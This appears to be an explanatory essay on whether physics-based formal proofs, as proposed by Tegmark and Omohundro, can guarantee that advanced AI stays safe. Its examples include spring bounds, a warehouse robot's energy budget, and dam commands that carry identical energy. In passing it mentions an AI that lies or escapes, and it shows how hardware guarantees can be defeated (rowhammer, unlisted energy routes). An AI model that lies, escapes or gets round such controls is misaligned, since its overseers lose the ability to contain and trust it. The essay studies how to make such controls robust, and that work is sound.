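# Whether proofs grounded in physics can guarantee how advanced AI behaves

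## What the proposal claims and what the objection says

Provably safe AI is a proposal for controlling advanced artificial intelligence by mathematical proof. Its best-known version comes from Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued in *Provably safe systems* that dangerous machines should act only after checking a proof that the action is safe. They called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work). Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), a larger group that included Tegmark and Omohundro, described a wider family of related methods under the name "guaranteed safe AI" in a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

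Engineers have long used proofs to find faults in software and chip designs. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the practice to locks, motors, drones and DNA synthesisers, which requires proofs about matter as well as code. They appeal to physics because no AI, however clever, can break a law of nature. Critics reply that the laws of nature allow almost everything people fear from AI, and that a law such as the conservation of energy is much too general to determine what an agent (a system that picks its own actions) will choose to do.

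### Proofs and their assumptions

A formal proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. The rules depend only on how symbols are arranged, so a short computer program can check every step without any knowledge of the subject.

Finding a proof is far harder than checking one, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. If each place in the proof can hold one of two symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, about a million for n = 20 and about a trillion for n = 40. A checker has to go through only the string it receives. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a system for machine-checked mathematics. The checker's running time grows linearly with the length of the proof. Arithmetic has a similar asymmetry. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is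 8,051 takes some work, but confirming that 83 and 97 are a solution takes one multiplication.

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make the search manageable, partly by breaking proofs into pieces. If a searcher can split the 40-symbol proof into two halves and find each half separately, the candidates drop from a trillion to about two million. Later results have supported this part of the proposal, and finding proofs is no longer the obvious weak point. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct 96 per cent of the time, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof from a person's statement of what the code should do, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the verification language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

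The lopsidedness also means that nobody has to trust the AI that searches for the proof, because a bad proof fails the check no matter who wrote it. People do need to trust the checker and understand the statement that the proof establishes.

They also need to believe the assumptions, which a checker can't confirm. Euclid's axioms yield a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But if a triangle is drawn on a globe from the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter of the way round from each other, its angles add up to 270. The proof is valid, but it assumes a flat surface, and the globe is curved. If Anyone Builds It, in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, quotes Einstein's remark that as far as the laws of mathematics are certain, "they do not refer to reality", and adds an example from computing. A circuit diagram may support a valid proof that a program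 cannot alter a certain memory cell, but real transistors differ from the ones in the diagram. In the "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electromagnetic disturbance changes the protected cell.

### Limits, laws and models

A guarantee is a statement, proved from listed assumptions, that a system will stay within a stated limit. The limit has to come from a specification, which states precisely what the system must always or never do. For example, a specification for a lift could say that the doors never open while the lift is moving. "The lift is safe" is too vague to be a specification until someone defines "safe".

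Some specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, and they concede that "don't drive humanity extinct" is harder to specify. They advise starting with the easy specifications, which would already be very useful. They also make a more ambitious proposal, that DNA synthesis machines should not run without a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks this is wildly beyond the state of the art, and says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a stretch of DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". A narrower specification, such as a ban on a fixed list of known sequences, would avoid most of that objection but provide a much weaker guarantee.

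A poker table can illustrate most of the physics terms the argument still needs. As long as nobody buys chips or cashes out, the chips move from player to player and their total stays the same. The total is a conserved quantity, like energy or electric charge in physics, and the table is a closed system, meaning that none of the quantity crosses its boundary. If players do buy in or cash out, a balance equation replaces the fixed total: the change in chips on the table equals the chips that arrive minus the chips that leave, plus any that someone produces at the table, which should be zero.

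The fixed total is a constraint, a law that rules out some changes without determining which of the remaining ones will happen. It means that the players can't all go home richer, but it doesn't determine who wins. Predicting the winner requires a dynamical model, a description of how a system's state changes from moment to moment, given its inputs. For the poker table, the model would have to include the cards and how each player plays them. Drivers who brake for a red light rely on a rough dynamical model of the car, in which its current speed and the pressure on the pedal determine where it stops.

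One can sometimes set limits on where a car will be without a model of its driver. A car that cannot exceed 100 kilometres an hour will be within 100 kilometres of Lyon one hour after leaving it. The circle of that radius around Lyon contains the car's reachable set, which is all the states it could get to within a given time under the stated assumptions. The circle ignores roads, traffic and the driver's wishes, so it includes many places the car could not reach in practice, but it leaves out no place where the car could be. Such a simplification is called a sound abstraction. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the wider family of methods, gives a similar example, in which a model that puts a temperature below 50 can be correct without giving the exact figure.

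The argument about the car used a constraint (the top speed) and a starting condition (Lyon at a known time). It is a constraint-only proof, meaning it has no dynamical model of the agent or its surroundings. Such proofs are attractive for AI safety because they hold whatever the agent is thinking. Marseille is more than 250 kilometres from Lyon, so the proof guarantees that people there are safe from this driver for at least an hour, but it does not guarantee the safety of cyclists in Lyon.

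### The case for acting only on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro start from a security mindset, which means assuming a capable adversary. They expect every AGI to be able to break into computers as well as the best human hackers, and some AGIs to be in the hands of people who mean harm. Tests and evaluations can reveal faults in a system but cannot show that none remain, and a capable adversary will look for the ones the testers missed. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those nobody thought to test. To support the case for proof, they argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, a result in logic, that there must be some way around any safety property that has no proof.

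The proposal's central step is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. This is hard to dispute because it is close to a tautology. The difficulty is in proving that a particular harm is impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting a proof check between the AI and any machine that could do serious damage. They work through a scenario in which terrorists use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it, spread it by drone and flood social media with their message. The proposal would put an obstacle at each stage. The AI that designs molecules would release only designs with a proof of safety, and data-centre chips would run only certified programs. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would need their own proofs before they operated, and the social media bots would fail a test that users are human. Tegmark and Omohundro call this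 equipment provably compliant hardware, built to act only after checking a proof or signature that the act obeys set rules. Because the plot needs every stage to succeed, one working check would stop it, provided the terrorists could not find an older machine without that check.

Tegmark (2023) presented the most ambitious version of the proposal in an earlier talk, given that December and also titled *Provably Safe AI*. Tegmark argued that guardrails that merely try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be impossible. The talk distinguished a weak sense of "provable", as when a lawyer persuades a judge, from the strong sense Tegmark intended, "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". The harms included someone hacking the nuclear codes to start a war and someone creating a designer pandemic.

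The worked example in the same talk was much more modest. Tegmark and a colleague, Ziming Liu, trained a small neural network to add binary numbers. An automated procedure then extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers proved in Dafny that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers absent from the training data. This is a real proof about a learned skill, but it involves no physics, and addition already has a specification that everyone agrees on.

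### Three claims that share a slogan

"It can't do what is provably impossible" can be read as at least three different claims, and evidence for one provides little support for the others.

One reading is that the laws of physics forbid the harm. Those laws do rule out some things, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of perpetual motion machines and travel faster than light. But they allow a nuclear launch, since engineers built the missiles to fly, and they allow a pandemic. Tegmark's strong sense of "provable" therefore fails for the harms the talk named if it is a claim about physics alone. The charitable reading is that physics, together with something people build, would make those harms impossible.

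That gives a different claim, that a device built on those laws prevents the harm. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of compliant hardware to "immutable laws of physics", but only as far as software is concerned. A program confined to a chip is bound by the chip's design, just as a video game character, however cunning, cannot walk through a wall if the game has no such move. An attacker outside the chip is not bound in this way and could physically tamper with it.

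The boldest claim, which Tegmark and Omohundro also make, is that the AI itself will not choose to do harm. They write that people who want to be sure that their AGI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons" should impose those requirements and never run a version that does not provably obey them. A sufficiently good device might prevent escape. Lying is different, because a lie breaks no physical law and can take the same physical resources as a true statement. Proving that a system never lies therefore requires proving something about how it decides what to write.

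The objection is that a conservation law only fixes a total, and harmful and harmless acts are usually equally consistent with it. A proof from such laws alone therefore rules out neither kind of act. Predicting which one the agent will take requires a model of the agent, which the laws do not provide. Hatfield-Dodds gives a similar example from software. A language model assigns each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability between 0 and 1. A rigorous proof that these probabilities always lie in that range would not show whether the model is about to write something dangerous.

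The objection from coarse laws defeats any constraint-only proof that an AI will choose well. It also defeats the idea that physics by itself forbids most of the harms at issue, though physics does rule out harms that need more energy, time or material than the agent can get, just as Marseille was out of the driver's range. The claim about devices survives, because someone who designs a lock does have a dynamical model of the lock, which covers how the bolt moves and what happens when a thief pushes on it. The designer doesn't need a theory of what thieves want. Whether the lock on the door matches the lock in the proof is a separate worry, which the objection doesn't address.

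Omohundro has since placed the proposal mostly on this safer ground. In August 2024, in the discussion under an article by Goldhaber and Omohundro, also called *Provably Safe AI*, a reader doubted that anyone could compute useful bounds on the behaviour of a large neural network. Omohundro conceded that trying might not be fruitful, but wrote that the approach does not need "to understand or constrain a complex AI". The AI can be inscrutable, but it must supply a program or a control policy along with a proof that this product meets the safety requirements. If it cannot, it "has no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". The immediate aim is to build infrastructure that withstands AI-driven attack, which does not involve predicting the attacker's thoughts.

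When another reader remarked that this seemed a much lower aim that left out AI-designed bioweapons, Omohundro answered that it was only the initial stage. Later stages might put absolute limits on the world's total computing power, on uncontrolled self-improvement and even on "AI agency". Unlike a limit on computing power, which still concerns devices, a limit on agency sounds more like a fact about minds, and Omohundro did not explain in that exchange how to specify it.

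The narrower version still relies on physics, which defines the attackers a proof must consider. Omohundro wrote that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers, and that for the most critical infrastructure this class should be every agent that obeys the laws of physics. The defender then doesn't have to guess what an attacker wants or how clever it is. But the proof has to cover every physically possible way of interfering with the device. Tegmark and Omohundro listed temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure as things such a device might need to sense, and left the list open with "etc."

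## Choosing physical laws to rest a proof on

A proof that covers every physically possible attack on a device needs laws of physics as premises to define what is possible. Some laws suit this purpose much better than others.

The safety proof for a spring lock might use Hooke's law, by which a spring's pull is proportional to its stretch. The law is accurate for small stretches but fails once the metal has permanently bent, so a burglar who learns that the proof uses it will pull harder. The proof can still use the law if it gives the largest stretch for which the law holds, and if an inspector can confirm that nothing in this particular lock lets the spring stretch further. A proof that uses conservation of electric charge needs no such limit, because nobody has ever found an exception to that law.

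A good premise has no known exceptions within a known range, and someone on site can check that the device stays inside that range. Hooke's law can meet both conditions for one spring at a time. The more ambitious hope is to find a theory that meets them for every device on Earth.

### How much of everyday physics is settled

Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argued that physicists already have a theory containing all the laws that underlie everyday phenomena, including those of biology, chemistry and technology. This "Core Theory" combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

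The argument depends on the Core Theory being an effective field theory, which describes matter and forces only below a certain energy, called the cutoff. Unknown processes above the cutoff can affect events below it only by shifting numbers that physicists have to measure anyway, such as the mass of a particle, or by adding corrections that shrink as the energy falls further below the cutoff. The theory therefore has a built-in range of validity, unlike Hooke's law.

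Carroll puts the cutoff at about 10¹¹ electronvolts and the energies of everyday life at no more than about 10⁹. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it moves through a potential difference of one volt, and 10⁹ of them is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, roughly ten billion times below the cutoff.

The argument uses crossing symmetry to rule out undiscovered particles within the tested range that could affect everyday objects. Crossing symmetry is a property of quantum field theories that relates the rates of different processes. If a new particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can collide and produce the new particle, and one rate determines the other. Collider experiments would therefore have detected any particle that interacts with ordinary matter strongly enough to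 affect a lock or a brain. Any particles still undiscovered must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in daily life.

Carroll claims an understanding only of "one particular level in one limited regime". The regime excludes black holes, neutron stars and the early universe, and the claim does not extend to dark matter or to whatever deeper theory underlies the Core Theory. Carroll also lists loopholes in the argument and says that it is not a proof. The argument assumes that quantum field theory is the right framework, and the evidence for this is experimental. A safety proof built on the Core Theory would inherit this uncertainty, though it would be among the smallest uncertainties in the whole project.

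The theory also helps with the on-site check. In a 2024 online discussion, Omohundro suggested using it to calculate how much time and energy an AI would need to create conditions the theory doesn't cover, for instance by making a black hole. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets to produce collisions of 1.3 × 10¹³ electronvolts, and an inspector would notice equipment of that size in a data centre.

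A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that cosmic rays bring high energies to Earth every day. Omohundro replied that most of them carry between 10⁶ and 10⁹ electronvolts, well inside the range. Much higher energies are rare. The Pierre Auger Observatory detected 27 events above 5.7 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts between 2004 and 2007, and an adversary would find it extremely hard to make more. That answers the worry about unknown physics, but an ordinary cosmic ray, which the Core Theory describes well, can still flip a bit in a memory chip. A proof about the chip has to allow for that.

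### The dispute over freezing water

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Dickson (2024) attacked the whole idea of grounding proofs in physics, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets. Omohundro replied under the article that people do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws, and cited Carroll.

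The sceptic offered to bet, at high odds, that at least one common everyday experience depends on physics that nobody yet understands, and expected that asking enough physicists would settle the matter. Another commenter had used the freezing of water as an analogy, and the sceptic later turned it into a thought experiment. It imagined a highly educated person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze or read about any experiment on it. The sceptic argued that this person would have no idea that water under pressure can form ice VII, one of ice's many crystal structures. The sceptic's broader complaint was that engineers do not derive their models from the fundamental theory. They use one set of simplifications for optical fibres and another for friction or semiconductors, often fit these to measurements of the phenomenon itself, and then overbuild to allow for whatever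 the models miss.

The commenter who had brought up water had worked on simulations of moving molecules, and took Omohundro's side on a narrow point. Given an imaginary computer of unlimited power, a simulation of water from the Standard Model alone, with no adjustable numbers, would produce the right freezing point. Real computers cannot do it, so the commenter set out a chain of approximations:

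- Gravity, neutrinos and the weak nuclear force have no relevant effect on freezing, so the calculation can leave them out.
- Quarks and gluons bind into protons and neutrons, and these into nuclei. Direct simulation had managed about two of these particles together, whereas an oxygen nucleus has 16, so this step already needs an approximation.
- What remains is nuclei, electrons and light. The theory of these is quantum electrodynamics, and two very different measurements of its central constant agree to about one part in 10⁸.
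- Simulations of molecules start from there and give results that match many bulk properties of materials.

A long-standing error suggests that researchers were not adjusting the last step to get the answer they wanted. As the commenter pointed out, the standard method for calculating the band gaps of semiconductors (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) gave values that were too small. Everyone in the field knew this, but the error remained for decades.

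The commenter was unsure whether anyone had calculated the freezing point of water in this way. Chemistry World's *Scientists finally calculate water's freezing point from scratch* describes such a calculation, which used machine learning to show the role of van der Waals forces, the weak attractions between molecules. Evidence from high-pressure ice supports both sides. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a simulation that predicted two phases of ice that nobody has yet found, so theory can make predictions ahead of observation. But when researchers at the Korean institute KRISS squeezed water in a diamond device, it turned into a form called ice XXI and then into ice VII, the sceptic's own example, instead of going straight to ice VI, the most stable form at that pressure. Classical theory predicts that a system will settle into its lowest-energy state, so it predicted the wrong route here.

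The two positions are compatible. Carroll argues that no everyday experiment will force a change in the basic laws, while the sceptic's strongest point is that nobody can work out most of what those laws imply. A reader of the exchange made the same point and added that Carroll would agree that further approximations are needed. Even the commenter who defended the physics probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification.

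The sceptic did argue against completeness itself. If nobody can calculate what the Standard Model predicts for turbulence or for a manufacturing process, a conflict between theory and observation could go unnoticed. The sceptic compared this to Newton's theory of gravity, whose small errors looked like noise until relativity explained them. But astronomers had noticed an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit by 1859, more than half a century before Einstein accounted for it, although many of them blamed an unseen planet. The other side replied that a new effect would have to show up in large collections of atoms yet leave no trace in precise measurements of a few. Those measurements leave little room for such an effect. Experiments have shown, for example, that the charges of the electron and the proton cancel to about one part in 10²¹. On the existing evidence, the basic laws look safe as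 premises, and the difficulty is in deriving a particular machine's behaviour from them.

### What engineers measure instead

Omohundro accepts that engineering models combine fundamental physics with experiment. A handbook of mechanical design contains equations for bearings, gears and springs, alongside tables of measured values such as the viscosity of lubricants and the loads at which ball bearings wear out. He cites the world's five million bridges as evidence that such models work. Engineers know the range over which their rules hold, and a proof checker such as Lean could confirm that a new design follows those rules.

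The sceptic replied that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could search for a design that satisfied every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that stronger proofs are therefore necessary.

Measured rules make weaker premises in this setting because an adversary can create conditions that the tests didn't cover. The table entry for a bearing summarises tests under conditions an engineer chose, but a bearing that lasts for years in clean oil may fail quickly if someone adds sand. The proof therefore has to state the tested conditions as assumptions, and the device has to maintain them.

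In the life sciences, even the list of parts is incomplete, and a complete theory of electrons would not supply the missing facts about cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a safety proof for DNA would require quantum chemistry, and that about 40 per cent of human RNA (the molecule that cells copy from DNA) is "just unknown".

Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, offered to write a guide to clear up misunderstandings about how physics supports engineering models. Jobst Heitzig, replying on the same mailing list, welcomed the plan but questioned the value of a guarantee when every model is wrong to some extent. He suggested reasoning from the worst case instead of from probabilities. For a measured quantity, this would mean using the largest value it could plausibly take, which gives a weaker result that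 is more likely to be true.

### Laws that need no derivation

Some laws avoid the problem of derivation. If every interaction between particles conserves energy, then so does a litre of water with its 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, because the total energy is the sum of the parts' energy. We can know this without predicting whether the water will become ice VI or ice VII. The sceptic's gap between basic theory and everyday behaviour is a gap in such predictions, so it doesn't affect conservation laws.

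Einstein drew a similar distinction in a 1919 article for *The Times*. A constructive theory builds up complicated phenomena from simple parts, as the kinetic theory of gases explains pressure by the motion of molecules. A principle theory starts from a general fact that experience has always confirmed and derives conditions that every process must satisfy. Einstein's example was thermodynamics, which starts from the impossibility of perpetual motion. He thought constructive theories give a fuller and clearer picture, while principle theories have more secure foundations. A constraint-only proof is meant to rest on principles alone. A dynamical model is usually constructive, and the engineer's measured tables mostly supply the values it needs.

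Omohundro gave an example of what a principle can do when another commenter objected that complex systems defy long-range calculation. Take a mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k. Its equation of motion is ma = −kx, where x is the distance from the resting point and a is the acceleration. The energy of the system is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where v is the speed. The rate of change of E is v(ma + kx), which the equation of motion makes zero, so E never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, and the mass can never be further from its resting point than √(2E/k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, that is 10 centimetres. The bound holds for a second or a century, and nobody has to calculate where the mass is at any moment.

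The bound in this example depends on a measured stiffness as well as on physical principle. A more important weakness for safety is that it assumes nothing outside is acting on the spring. If someone gives the mass a shove that adds 3 joules, the energy rises to 4 joules and the bound doubles to 20 centimetres, without any law of physics being broken.

### Whether the laws themselves need shielding

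Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, thinks this is the normal condition of physical laws. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argued that most laws hold only inside "nomological machines", stable arrangements of parts shielded from outside disturbance. A laboratory experiment is one, and the solar system is nearly a natural one. Outside such arrangements, there may be no law that fits. Cartwright borrowed an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, in which the wind sweeps a banknote across a city square. Mechanics has no model that predicts where the banknote will land, and she saw no good reason to assume that one must exist.

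If Cartwright is right about all laws, a proof from physics is only as reliable as the system's shielding from outside influences. John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith disagreed in "*Ceteris Paribus* Lost" (2002), arguing that the laws of fundamental physics hold without the proviso "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). Newton's law of gravitation, for instance, gives the gravitational force between two masses, whatever other forces act on them. Predicting an orbit from the law does require a proviso, because the calculation assumes that all the forces present have been listed. If a passing star that was left off the list disturbs the planet, the prediction will be wrong, but this doesn't show that the law is false.

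For conservation laws, Earman, Roberts and Smith have the better of this. A banknote in the wind exchanges energy and momentum with the air, and the books balance however badly anyone predicts its path. (General relativity has no simple law of total energy for an expanding universe, which makes no difference to a device on Earth.)

A safety proof needs slightly more than this, because it has to cover methods of attack that nobody has thought of. Marc Lange, in *Because Without Cause* (2016), distinguished two ways in which energy conservation could be true. It might be a coincidence that every force that exists conserves energy. Or conservation might be a constraint on any possible force, so that it would have held even if the forces had been different. Lange defended the constraint reading as a serious possibility that fits how physicists use these laws. If this reading is correct, even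 an undiscovered force would have to conserve energy.

History gives this some support. In the 1920s physicists found that electrons from beta decay, a type of radioactive decay, carried away less energy than conservation required. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up strict conservation, but Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle took the rest. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines announced its detection in 1956. Within a year, however, another assumed law failed. Physicists had thought that the laws of nature make no distinction between a process and its mirror image, until an experiment led by Chien-Shiung Wu showed that beta decay does distinguish between them. A general principle can therefore fail for a force on which it hasn't been tested. Energy conservation has been tested for every known force and has held, which is strong evidence but not certainty.

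Pauli's particle, the neutrino, also shows a difficulty with relying on conservation of energy in a proof. The missing energy had left the experiment by a route that nobody had listed, and a proof could overlook such a route too.

### An energy budget for a robot

Suppose a designer wants to prove a limit on how much energy a 50-kilogram warehouse robot can give out. Its battery holds 1.8 megajoules (half a kilowatt-hour). The designer draws a boundary around the robot's outer casing and writes a balance equation:

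energy at the end = energy at the start + energy in − energy out

No term for production appears, because nothing creates energy. If the designer counts only energy that the robot could release, the amount left at the end cannot be less than zero. It follows that

energy out ≤ energy at the start + energy in

A fully charged robot standing still can release at most 1.8 megajoules if no energy can enter it, whatever its software does. This limit does not account for the robot's interactions with the rest of the warehouse.

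| Event | Assumption | Energy in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plugs it in | 500 watts for one hour | 1,800,000 joules |
| Someone pushes it | 200 newtons over 3 metres | 600 joules |
| It falls off a loading dock | 50 kilograms through 2 metres | about 980 joules |
| Someone swaps the empty battery for a full one | 1.8 megajoules | 1,800,000 joules |

An hour plugged into the socket doubles the energy limit to 3.6 megajoules, and a day raises it to 45, so the guarantee has to state a period of time as well as an amount of energy. The push and the fall barely change the total, but a fall from the loading dock could still injure someone below.

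The entries for the fall also depend on where the designer draws the boundary. If the boundary is the robot's casing, gravity does work on the robot from outside, and the fall counts as energy coming in. If the boundary also includes the Earth, the same 980 joules were inside from the start, as the energy of a raised weight, and the fall only converts them into motion. Both accounts are correct, but a designer who mixes them will count the fall twice or miss it.

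The robot's initial energy must be estimated as carefully as the energy flows. Dickson warned that even with complete physical laws, a proof would lack accurate data about initial conditions. For example, the robot's battery gauge shows the charge available to the motors but omits the chemical energy in the plastic casing. A kilogram of common plastic releases around 40 megajoules when it burns, more than twenty times what the battery holds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², the robot's mass corresponds to about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules. The Core Theory gives good grounds for ignoring nearly all of that energy, since no everyday process converts much of a robot's mass into energy, but it doesn't justify ignoring a fire. The designer must either add the plastic to the energy budget or assume that the casing will not burn. That assumption is a measured engineering claim, which an adversary could try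 to violate by taking a blowtorch to the casing.

The hardest part is ensuring that the list of inflows is complete. A charging coil under the floor would add energy without a plug, and so would sunlight if someone fitted a solar panel. If the list omits a route, the balance equation still holds, but the limit the designer calculated from it may be wrong. If the designer has no limit on the inflow, the equation allows any output, because a large enough inflow could supply it.

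Engineers therefore still have to meet Cartwright's shielding condition. The law of energy conservation needs no shielding, as Earman, Roberts and Smith maintained, but the figure of 1.8 megajoules does. They must either cover the socket, lock the battery compartment and keep the robot away from ledges, or measure the energy that comes in by each route and use the worst case in the equation.

A larger boundary can shorten the list of crossings to watch, but it also encloses a much larger store of energy that the designer has to account for. If it surrounds the whole warehouse, the plug, the floor coil and the pushing all fall inside, and a meter on the mains cable measures most of the electricity coming in. The spare batteries and forklift fuel are also inside, as are the workers, who each get about 10 megajoules a day from food.

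## Testing whether a conservation law can tell safe behaviour from unsafe

The 1.8-megajoule limit on the warehouse robot holds for every program it could run, including one that stacks boxes and one that rams the shelves. This makes the limit dependable, but it also means the limit can't be used to tell which program is running. A conservation law can prove the safety properties that depend only on a total like this one, but it can't prove the others. A short test shows whether a given property is of the first kind.

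The mass on a frictionless spring has properties of both kinds. Suppose the mass is 1 kilogram, the stiffness 100 newtons per metre and the energy 0.5 joules. The bound on its displacement, √(2E/k), is √(2 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.1 metres, so the mass can never reach a wine glass 12 centimetres from the resting point. Now suppose a press comes down at noon on everything to the right of the resting point. At noon the mass might be 6 centimetres to the right or 6 centimetres to the left, moving at 0.8 metres a second. On either side, the spring holds 0.18 joules and the other 0.32 joules are kinetic, so no argument from energy can show whether the press will hit the mass. Predicting that requires knowing where the mass started and calculating its motion with a dynamical model.

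### The argument over the spring

Omohundro first brought up the spring in reply to another commenter, Seth Herd, who had argued that even if everything is calculable in principle, nobody can usefully calculate what a complex system will do far into the future. Three bodies pulling on one another by gravity are already hard to predict. A brain-sized neural network has many more parts, and the physical world it acts on adds further difficulty. In *All of Steve_Omohundro's Comments + Replies*, Omohundro answered that simulation is only one way to prove things about a system.

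Herd accepted this for springs but doubted that a mind made of neural networks would allow any "such neat simplifications". The only one Herd could suggest was that sapient beings do what they think will further their goals. That predicts behaviour only roughly, and using it requires knowing how the system represents and understands its goals. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, and pointed out that even programs for solving randomly generated logic puzzles can behave unpredictably. But he maintained that people can still constrain such systems and prove that they stay within those constraints. He also thought people could often distil what an intelligent system does on one task into simple code with provable properties.

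A data centre obeys conservation of energy as strictly as a spring does. An engineer with a meter on the power cable can work out the most heat it will give off this year without understanding any of the models inside, so complexity doesn't rule out neat simplifications of neural networks as hardware. Herd's doubt about such simplifications is better founded if it concerns what the network will decide. Omohundro's answer moves from laws of nature to constraints that people impose. Unlike conservation of energy, an imposed constraint holds only while something enforces it.

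### The same-values test

To test whether conservation laws alone can prove that a system will stay safe, we can list its conserved quantities, note their starting values, and check whether any harmful state has the same values. If one does, no such proof exists.

The argument takes a few lines. Write Q for the list of conserved quantities and q for their starting values.

1. The premises are that Q equals q at the start and that Q never changes.
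2. Suppose A is a safe state, B is a harmful state, and Q equals q in both. A system that starts in A and later turns up in B satisfies both premises.
3. A valid proof has a conclusion that is true in every case where its premises are true.
4. A proof that the system stays safe would therefore have to be true of the system that turns up in B. It is false of that system, so the proof is not valid.

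Conversely, if every state with Q equal to q is safe, then the system is always safe, because it is always in one of those states.

If the premises allow B to be reached, no prover, however intelligent, can prove that B is unreachable. Tegmark and Omohundro rest their case on the same principle, that no system can prove a falsehood.

A system that fails the test may still be safe, since the real laws of motion may never take it from A to B. Proving that it is safe requires another premise, which is sometimes easy to justify. For example, suppose a 10-gram marble is released in a smooth bowl on a table, 3 centimetres above the bottom of the bowl. The rim is 5 centimetres above the bottom. The specification is that the marble never reaches the floor, 80 centimetres below. Conservation of energy alone cannot prove this, because a marble skidding across the floor at about 4 metres a second has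 the same total energy as the one in the bowl. The proof works if we add the premise that a marble cannot get from one place to another without passing through the places between. To leave the bowl, the marble must cross the rim, which takes 4.9 millijoules, and it has only 2.9.

If we assume that objects move continuously, the test has to cover only the states that the marble could reach by an unbroken path without its energy changing, rather than every state with the right energy. This is still a constraint-only proof, since nobody has to calculate how the marble rolls. Walls and locked doors are so useful in safety arguments because they limit which states can be reached by an unbroken path.

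The test is harder for open systems. If up to 2 joules can flow in, the proof has to cover every state that the starting energy plus 2 joules would allow. Each additional route for energy enlarges this set of states and makes it more likely to include a harmful one.

### Two messages with the same energy

Suppose a control room sends commands to the gate of a dam by cable. Each letter takes eight bits, and the transmitter uses Manchester coding, a scheme from early Ethernet networks. Every bit consists of one pulse of positive voltage and one of negative voltage, and their order determines whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. If the pulses are 1 volt, the cable's impedance is 50 ohms and each bit lasts a microsecond, then a bit carries

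1² / 50 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ joules

The commands OPEN and SHUT both have 32 bits, so each carries 0.64 microjoules. Both transfer zero net charge, because every positive pulse has a matching negative one. If people are swimming below the dam, OPEN is harmful and SHUT is harmless. A conservation law cannot distinguish them, because their conserved values are the same, so any specification that the control room never sends a harmful command fails the test. All of the about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit messages have this same energy and net charge.

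Engineers could read the order of the pulses, as the gate's receiver does, but the order is not a conserved quantity. Any device along the line can rewrite it without changing the totals, and if the sender encrypts the message, the pulses for OPEN could come in almost any order. Knowing the command is also not enough to tell whether it is safe. In a flood, with the reservoir about to spill over the top, SHUT might be the message that kills people. Deciding which message is harmful takes a model of the gate, the reservoir and the valley, and some knowledge of who is in the valley.

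It also doesn't help much if the harmful message is longer, because the sender of a harmless message can pad it with spaces to the same length, giving both messages the same totals. A cap on length does rule out every message above the cap, harmful or not, and some limits on what an AI system can copy or transmit work this way.

### Looking for more conserved quantities

Energy and charge are a short list, and a longer one might separate states that these two do not. For N bodies moving under their own gravity, *Basic Celestial Mechanics* (2016) derives ten conserved quantities:

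- three for the total momentum, one in each direction of space
- three for the centre of mass, which moves in a straight line at a steady speed, so that its starting position is fixed
- three for the total angular momentum, a measure of how much the system is rotating and about which axis
- one for the total energy

Specifying the state of N bodies takes 6N numbers, three for the position of each body and three for its velocity. A pair of stars takes 12, so the ten conserved quantities leave only two free. Three bodies leave eight free. The same ten quantities are also conserved for isolated matter more generally. A gram of silicon contains about 2 × 10²² atoms, and specifying the positions and velocities of their nuclei alone takes about 1.3 × 10²³ numbers. Adding electric charge and the number of atoms of each chemical element gives a little over a hundred conserved quantities, which is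 still tiny compared with 10²³.

In the late nineteenth century, the main strategy for solving the N-body problem was to find enough independent conserved quantities, according to *Understanding the Dynamics of Collision and Near-Collision Motions in the N-Body Problem* (2012). In 1887 Heinrich Bruns proved that the ten known ones are the only independent ones that are algebraic functions of the positions and velocities. In 1893 Simon Newcomb was still lamenting that nobody had found any others.

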